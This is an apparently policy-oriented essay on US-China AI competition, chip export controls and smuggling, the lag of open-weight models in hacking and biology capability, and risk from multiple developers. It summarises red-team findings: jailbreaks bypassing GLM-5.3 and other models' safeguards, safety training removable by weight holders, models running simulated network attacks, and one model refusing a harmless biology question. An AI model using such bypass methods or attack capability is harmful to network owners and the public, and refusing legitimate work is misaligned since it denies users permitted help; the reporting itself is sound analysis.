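Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, as those numbers imply, a 14-fold advantage would make research a little under four times as fast. These are rough guesses, not measurements. Parrack also argues that the United States could accept slower frontier research, and that case is stronger if extra compute speeds up research a lot.

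The national advantage is much larger than 3.5 to 1, perhaps because several American developers and many other companies share the country's chips. At 9 to 1, China could pool all its AI chips for one project and have more compute than any American company with less than a ninth of America's total. Parrack considers this objection, but pooling would also take chips from Chinese companies that need them to serve customers.

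Scarce compute may help research in some ways. Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while leaders may stick to familiar methods because they lose more when a run fails. RAND replies in its commentary on DeepSeek that if scarcity produced better research, startups with few chips would lead the field. Both views can be right because leaders can also use any method that a follower publishes.

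RAND notes that a developer can use a widely deployed model to generate new training data and refine its reasoning, so a company that runs its model more may improve it faster.

Of the four advantages, this one is likely to last longest. There is no obvious point at which more research progress stops being useful, and as AI does more of the research, more compute lets a developer run more AI researchers. Yet followers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having much less compute, probably because they can copy much of what the leaders discover. If the leaders kept more of their methods and best models to themselves, their faster research would matter much more.

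## Do chip export controls still work when models converge?

American export controls on AI chips haven't kept Chinese models far behind, but they do seem to limit how widely China can use those models. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 to keep the most powerful chips out of China. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, partly by using American chips they bought before a ban, rented abroad or, according to US officials and reporters, obtained through smugglers. It is therefore hard to tell whether they would have kept up if the controls had no such gaps.

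### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which chips need an export licence and who gets one. Its first rules left a large gap. Nvidia designed the H800 chip, which met the legal limits but matched the performance of the restricted H100, according to RAND's commentary on DeepSeek. BIS noticed within a month but didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance but fast memory, making it useful for running models. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer.

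A bigger reversal followed in December 2025. According to the legal news site JD Supra, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The US tightened the rules again in May 2026, when BIS stated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, a requirement dating from 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Some subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have been buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* notes that the guidance let data centres keep using chips they already had.

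In November, BIS restricted chip rentals as well. It also put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, on the Entity List, which restricts what exporters can supply to listed companies. Shilov (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the listing also covers six Megaspeed affiliates.

### What is in force now?

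For direct sales to China, the main rule is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. The H200, at about 15,800 TPP, qualifies for case-by-case review. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for anything more powerful.

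The seller must certify that exports won't delay American orders and that shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely.

The November rule covers data centres anywhere that serve companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will give such companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round the controls by renting chips in third countries.

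Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s. On the assumptions used earlier for Horinger, they could run about 14,000 copies of Kimi K3. Pretraining K3 on them would take about a year if it required 10^25 FLOP and the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across connected sites, but it might be able to serve customers from several unconnected ones.

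The rule took effect on November 19, but data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule's full effect is still to come.

Direct sales have meanwhile stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, then said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November rule does not include withdrawing the policy of considering such sales.

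### Did DeepSeek prove the controls futile?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Chinese engineers with few chips can't get better results by adding more, so they look for efficient methods, while American engineers feel less pressure to do so. Once China can also make leading chips, it will have both the efficient methods and the computing power. Brookings added that Chinese companies could already buy banned chips on the black market or use chips in other countries. It recommended that the US try to advance faster than China instead of trying to slow it down.

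Companies with plenty of chips seem to have found similar savings, and DeepSeek does not seem to have been very short of chips when it trained V3, which makes this argument much weaker. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek's methods trailed those of the American leaders. Amodei guessed that the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly owned were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. RAND adds that DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the controls began. DeepSeek never worked under tight controls, so V3 is poor evidence of what they would do.

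Moonshot trained Kimi K3 after years of controls, which looks like stronger evidence for Brookings's argument, but it may also have used restricted chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Chinese financing filings indicate Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, K3 shows that restricted chips get past the controls, as Brookings also argued, but not that China can do without American chips.

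The controls may still have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* makes this argument and reports that China has ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. But lifting the controls might not reverse the push for domestic chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that permission to buy H200s doesn't appear to have weakened China's effort to replace American technology.

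### Can China get millions of chips anyway?

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important, because companies spend the savings from cheaper training on better models and so always have a use for more chips. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might then use it to build still better AI and make their lead last. Amodei feared that if China could get the chips, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead.

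His case depends on China not being able to get millions of chips some other way. He thought a company could hide $1 billion of chip purchases, but that hiding $10 billion would be hard and $100 billion harder still.

Reporters and analysts have since described more smuggling than he seems to have expected. Grunewald cites a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. Megaspeed itself imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company and couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

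Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, look for smuggling in trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The main reason is that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them first, so a server sent through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China's figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They also estimate, partly from private data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

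If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to a million chips. That is far more than China has received under licence:

| Chips | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| H200s delivered under licence by November 2026 | 40,000 to 70,000 |
| The most that the January rule could allow | 1 million |
| China's own production in 2026, in H200 equivalents | 250,000 |
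| Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | 750,000 to 1 million |

The lower figure for licensed H200s is Grunewald's, from just before Nvidia published its sales. The higher one assumes that the $2.4 billion bought chips at about $34,000 each, the average price Megaspeed paid. The next two rows come from the Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, which estimated that the January rule could give China about four times as much computing power as its own factories would produce that year. Sales stayed far below that limit. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were negligible and that both governments were scrutinising them.

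Amodei was too confident that smuggling would stay small. He was right that smuggling on this scale is hard to hide, since some of it shows up in public statistics, but that didn't stop it. But he was arguing for well-enforced controls, and the actual controls weren't well enforced. Even with the smuggling, China has only about a seventh of America's AI compute.

### Stockpiles and Huawei's chips

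RAND argued in February 2025 that controls take time to work and become more restrictive as the leaders buy better chips. The controls restrict experiments and deployment more than any single training run. On this view, DeepSeek-V3 came too early to test them.

Delays in making the rules gave Chinese companies time to stock up. Reports of a planned American ban on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, appeared in July 2024, but the ban took effect only in December. RAND thinks China probably bought enough in those months to supply its own chipmakers for some time. Huawei also obtained at least several hundred thousand dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of the controls.

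In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected those TSMC dies to run out within nine months, but thought that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, could make replacements. SMIC's capacity for advanced chips was due to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those to make millions of dies for its Ascend chips.

Even with that capacity, China's chip output is still far below Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress estimate implies that all of China's chipmakers combined would produce the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s in 2026, less than twice Megaspeed's total. Quality has been part of the problem. Huawei's Ascend 910B, from 2022, was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation.

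DeepSeek's experience is also evidence against the claim that the controls were futile. Its use of Huawei's chips delayed one of its models, and its chief executive has complained about the ban on advanced chips, although a chief executive has reason to blame any shortcomings on a chip shortage.

RAND's account fits this evidence well, but it is hard to disprove because if Chinese models keep up, a defender of the controls can always say that stockpiles haven't run out or that smugglers filled the gap. The November rule offers a better test. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and say that data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. If the US enforces the rule and Chinese developers still expand their services and train much larger models through 2027, RAND's explanation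 will look wrong, unless Huawei's output rises enough to explain the growth.

### A delay or a lasting gap?

Fogelson and colleagues argue that export controls only delay a rival on measures with a ceiling, but on measures without one, they can keep the rival behind for as long as they limit its compute.

The growth rates in *Meek Models* give a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a Chinese developer needs 100 times its present effective compute to do some fixed task well. If its budget stays the same, better hardware and algorithms increase its effective compute 3.92-fold a year. If controls blocked every improvement in its hardware, better algorithms alone would still increase it 2.8-fold a year:

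time with better hardware = ln 100 / ln 3.92 ≈ 3.4 years

time without it = ln 100 / ln 2.8 ≈ 4.5 years

Even a complete block on better chips would delay the developer by about 13 months in this example. That could be valuable if the US used the time to prepare, but the developer would still reach the capability. The delay would be much longer if controls also forced the developer to give up chips it already had, or if leading developers stopped sharing their algorithms.

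Two findings would count against Fogelson and colleagues. The first is that a restricted developer stops improving on a fixed task well below the ceiling. So far Chinese models have kept improving on such tasks, and DeepSeek V4 scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on CAISI's mathematics tests. The second is that a restricted developer closes the gap on a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, while its compute still grows more slowly than the leaders'. METR's results for Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 show no sign of this, but two models are too few to settle the question. Even if the gap lasts, the controls may not be the cause, because Chinese developers are also short of money.

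Their argument is the most useful of the four for deciding what controls can achieve, because it allows the answer to differ between uses of AI. RAND's argument better explains why the effects have been slow to appear.

### From denying a capability to limiting its scale

If China can build models about as good as America's, export controls can no longer deny it most of what today's models do. The controls can still limit how many copies it runs and how many people and projects it can serve.

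Suppose the US ended all smuggling and remote access. Grunewald estimates that these routes probably supply almost half of China's AI compute, so China could run only a little over half as many copies of any given model. The effect on its lag would be much smaller. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, doubling a compute deficit adds:

extra lag = ln 2 / ln 14 ≈ 0.26 years

That is about three months. The policy looks like a failure if the goal is to keep Chinese models years behind, but a success if the goal is to limit how many cyberattacks China can run at once or how much of its economy it can automate.

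Recent rules already fit the second aim better. The January rule caps sales at a share of American purchases, and the November rule lets Chinese companies rent a limited amount of computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology describes rules on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments towards managing how much computing power a country accumulates and how it is used.

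Limiting scale is harder to enforce than a ban because it requires tracking chips and their users for years after a sale. Nvidia's trouble finding Megaspeed's chips shows how easily that tracking can fail. RAND also described BIS as chronically short of money and staff. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress is considering a bill on remote access, but every new restriction costs American chipmakers and cloud companies business.

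Chip controls don't stop distillation, because a developer can collect a rival model's answers without owning the chips that produced them. If distillation saves followers as much compute as in the earlier example, ending it would add about five months to their lag, compared with three for ending all chip smuggling and remote access. But ending distillation wouldn't reduce the number of model copies China could run.

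American developers can't realistically stop followers from training on their models' answers. Their terms of service already restrict the practice, and Anthropic says Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get around its rules. Developers could check customers' identities more strictly, much as the January rule makes buyers of H200s screen their remote users. That would put off some legitimate customers, and it wouldn't recover the answers that followers have already collected.

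The US has given up its main attempt to control exports of AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed most of it, including the export category for weights. That category could have helped keep American weights out of China, but it would not have restricted the models that Chinese developers train and publish themselves.

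## How quickly do dangerous capabilities spread to open models?

In 2026, open-weight models lagged leading closed models in hacking ability by about four to seven months. Evaluators have done much less testing in biology, but one estimates that the lag there is also a few months. Chip controls do little to stop criminals from using a model that is already public, and nobody can withdraw it.

### From a lag to a countdown

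Direct rivals care which of them has the better model, but a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network only needs a model good enough to do it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. A government can follow the frontier by watching the few companies with enormous data centres. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so following it would mean watching more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

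The cost of training a model with a given capability can fall quickly. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today. If the cost falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, it will be $1.6 million in three years. At the 16-fold rate that MIRI measured, it will be about $24,000. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people pay only to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

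The threshold can move, especially in computer security. When defenders repair the flaws that today's models can find, attackers need a better model. Defenders with access to the frontier can therefore use the lag to get ahead, and what matters is whether they finish in time:

time exposed = time needed to prepare − head start

If an open-weight model matches a frontier capability after five months and hospitals need 12 months to secure their networks against it, they are exposed for seven months if they start when the capability first appears at the frontier, and for all 12 if they wait until the open-weight model comes out.

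### Why safeguards don't bind people who hold the weights

A closed developer runs its model on its own computers, so every request passes through systems it controls. It can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users, repair a safeguard that fails and withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy running on somebody else's computer. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and a copy keeps that training. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

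Z.ai screened risky requests to its August 2026 model GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service.

GLM-5.3's safety training was fairly weak, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never got past those of Claude models. Fasano and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

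CAISI, which doesn't sell models, got more mixed results when it tested the earlier GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Those tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and security professionals do the same work legitimately, so it's hard to tell from the request who is asking.

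Closed models rely heavily on the safeguards around them. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, describes tests of OpenAI's newest model before its release. With outside screening switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity checks. Every version with full safeguards refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests even without the screening. If OpenAI had released the early version's weights openly, it could have published a better version later, but the first would still be in circulation.

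These safeguards can be bypassed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards on many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. People can also misuse AI without open weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

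### The lag in cyber capability

In the summer of 2026, AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated computer networks. Each task tested a particular skill, and each model had five attempts at it. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone technical with little security background, while the hardest 8 usually require more than ten years' experience. In the simulated networks, a model had to carry out a long attack by itself.

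| Measurement | Open-weight model | About level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed to 4 to 7 months. This estimate rests on only two new models, and V4 Pro did worse on the networks than the table suggests. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But the figure for GLM-5.2 on short tasks looks reliable, since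 CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, as did the security company Irregular in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict how quickly open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. Epoch AI gave a first answer in October. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on a version of Epoch's capabilities index built from security tests. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165 in April, and the frontier had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

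Epoch's figure of 6 to 7 months isn't directly comparable to AISI's 4 to 7, because AISI counted from one model's release to another's, while Epoch counted back from October. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights at about the end of August, so the lag between releases was roughly five months. Open models therefore seem to have kept pace through the jump, though they didn't quite reach Mythos.

The overall lag across 17 benchmarks has grown since early 2025, while the lag in cyber capabilities seems to have shrunk. Targeted training may explain part of the difference. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A lab behind the frontier that concentrates on one dangerous skill may catch up in that skill sooner than it does overall.

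### What Kimi K3 did in a simulated attack

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, and their report shows why distance from the frontier can be a misleading measure of danger. The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

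*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed points out that step 17 is less than halfway in practice, because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. K3 was also well behind the leading models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

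K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Someone attacking many badly protected companies may not care that a better model would succeed more often. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it has initial access.

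That conclusion doesn't extend to well-defended companies. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path its designers had deliberately left open. In a real network, failed attempts might alert defenders before one succeeds. One success in ten attempts is also too little data to estimate the true success rate precisely.

For misuse, the test probably overstates the American lead in one respect, because the evaluators switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from K3 even though it is the weaker model.

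Cost is unlikely to hold such a person back. AISI estimates that one full attempt at the network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

GLM-5.3 has since gone further than GLM-5.2 on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in an Irregular suite of long attacks, though that may have been a different suite.

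### Biology

Evaluators have not published a comparison for biology as detailed as AISI's for hacking. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models it had tested. CAISI graded only willingness and detail, not accuracy, and a detailed wrong answer may set back a would-be attacker.

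A small test suggests that open models can answer a harmless biology question well. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the molecular biologist Joshua Quick graded AI models' reports on a method for preparing patients' samples. The open models K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85 percent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75 percent. Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The ranking means little because the test had one question and one judge, and K3 fell to 75 percent on a lower effort setting. But the refusal shows that strict safeguards can keep legitimate researchers from getting help with harmless questions.

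Models that answer test questions well don't necessarily help anyone in a laboratory. A 2025 trial found no clear benefit to novices from using language models in laboratory work. Many people attribute this to tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another cause. Newer models are more accurate, and open models will probably become so too. If wrong advice was part of the protection in 2025, that part is weakening, though novices still need hands-on skill, equipment and materials. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also stresses that test scores are far from an estimate of real danger.

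Removing hazardous biology from the training data could protect a model even after its release, because the model never learns the material and later users have no hidden knowledge to unlock. Turner mentions experiments of this kind among the work he follows. None of these evaluations of GLM-5.2 or K3 compared the model with a version trained without such data, so they don't show how much filtering would protect a leading open model. A user could still give the model the missing documents or train it on them. A strong model might also work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, and removing that too would make the model useless to doctors. Filtering seems even less promising for hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that customers pay for.

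### What defenders can do with the time

Toner calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For computer security, her suggestions include helping operators of power and water systems rework their defences, building frontier capabilities into widely used security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

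Toner wants governments to lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases somewhat and forecasting dangerous capabilities. She thinks trying to stop the spread permanently would require ever more surveillance and would still fail. *Meek Models* reaches a similar idea from the scaling law. Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, reports that Gundlach and Lynch describe a "governance window" in which large organisations are still ahead and regulators can write safety standards. That window closes once, when small developers catch up, whereas Toner's buffer restarts with each new capability. This makes the buffer more useful for planning, though it is much shorter.

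Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is the largest attempt so far to use such an interval. Selected partners used Claude Mythos Preview to secure software. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That gives those organisations a large head start, but each flaw remains a risk to users until the software's developer fixes it and they install the fix.

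Estimates of the head start range from a little under five months to about seven. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos at building exploits, which gives the lower figure. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 is still 5 points below Mythos. The frontier has lately gained about 2 points a month, so open models would need another two or three months to close the gap if they improve as fast, which gives the higher figure. Either is a short time for a hospital or a water company to prepare.

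Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3, giving it first to security partners and publishing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The delay sets a welcome precedent, though two weeks leaves little time to fix anything.

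Others doubt that restricting models should be the main defence. The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argued that adaptation is needed alongside changes to what models can do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call limits on access brittle because one discovery that makes training cheaper could undo them. They consider Glasswing important but insufficient. They would rather pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and small government agencies, and, in biology, control the later physical steps, such as buying materials.

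This is persuasive as a long-term plan, but such work takes time, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little of it. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that political infighting was slowing preparations while leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Toner herself doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived at once.

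### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

Defenders can download the same models. A hospital or a small company can run one privately, without sending details of its weaknesses to an outside firm or waiting for an invitation to a scheme like Glasswing. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

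History partly supports Delangue. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools mainly made software safer. But for a while in the early days of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites.

Attackers still benefit from the delay between writing a security fix and delivering it. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after its makers had published the fixes but before they had sent them to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Better AI could help Firefox's makers test and ship fixes faster, but users who rarely update or who depend on old equipment would stay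 exposed.

Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had released Mythos's weights in April. He noted that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible harm. Then came a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in popular software, which some called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive overhaul of how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

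The quiet month and the bad October don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders may have been the first to find a disclosed flaw, and victims often take months to discover an intrusion or never report it. The record so far is consistent with an uneven result, where large software companies can use strong models to repair their products quickly while organisations with old systems and few security staff fall behind. A few extra months before the next open release would help those organisations more than access to the model.

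## Do more developers make the world safer or less safe?

Each additional developer makes it more likely that somebody causes a disaster, but also that somebody finds a defence everyone needs. Having several developers of similar strength also makes it harder for any one company or government to seize power with AI. Unless defences are nearly perfect, a handful of developers is probably safer than either one or thirty.

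### The worst, the best or the sum

A public good is something that everyone benefits from, whether or not they helped to provide it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, treat AI safety this way. Economists traditionally added up what each person contributed to such a good. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways:

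- Summation: X = x1 + x2 + … + xN
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x1, x2, …, xN
- Best shot: X = the largest of x1, x2, …, xN

If each landowner on an island builds one stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Only the best result matters when several laboratories look for a cure.

The number of developers affects these three measures differently. Suppose each developer's safety effort is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100. With three developers, the worst scores 25 on average and the best 75. With 30, the worst scores about 3 and the best about 97. The expected average is 50 in both cases.

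Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people leave the work to others least when the outcome depends on the smallest contribution (the weakest link) and most when it depends on the largest (the best shot). In the weakest-link case, a landowner who neglects his part of a shared flood wall floods his own land too. This is mildly encouraging for AI, but the incentive only helps if developers know how weak their own safety work is.

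### When one mistake is enough

If any developer can cause a disaster alone, the weakest link decides. Suppose each of N developers independently has a chance p of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the yearly risk from each developer, is 1 percent, the total risk is about 3 percent a year with three developers and 26 percent with 30. Three developers also reach a cumulative risk of 26 percent after ten years, so keeping the number small delays the danger without removing it.

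Nobody knows the real value of p. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome even with cost-effective precautions. These estimates are for the whole world and don't measure how much risk each developer adds.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that some newcomers may tolerate more risk or care more about profit. If the 27 newcomers were each twice as risky as the original three developers, the total risk would be 44 percent. But newcomers have weaker models, which may do less damage. If each newcomer's risk were only 0.1 percent, the total would be about 6 percent.

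The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually produce something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals from causing mass harm and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim it is true.

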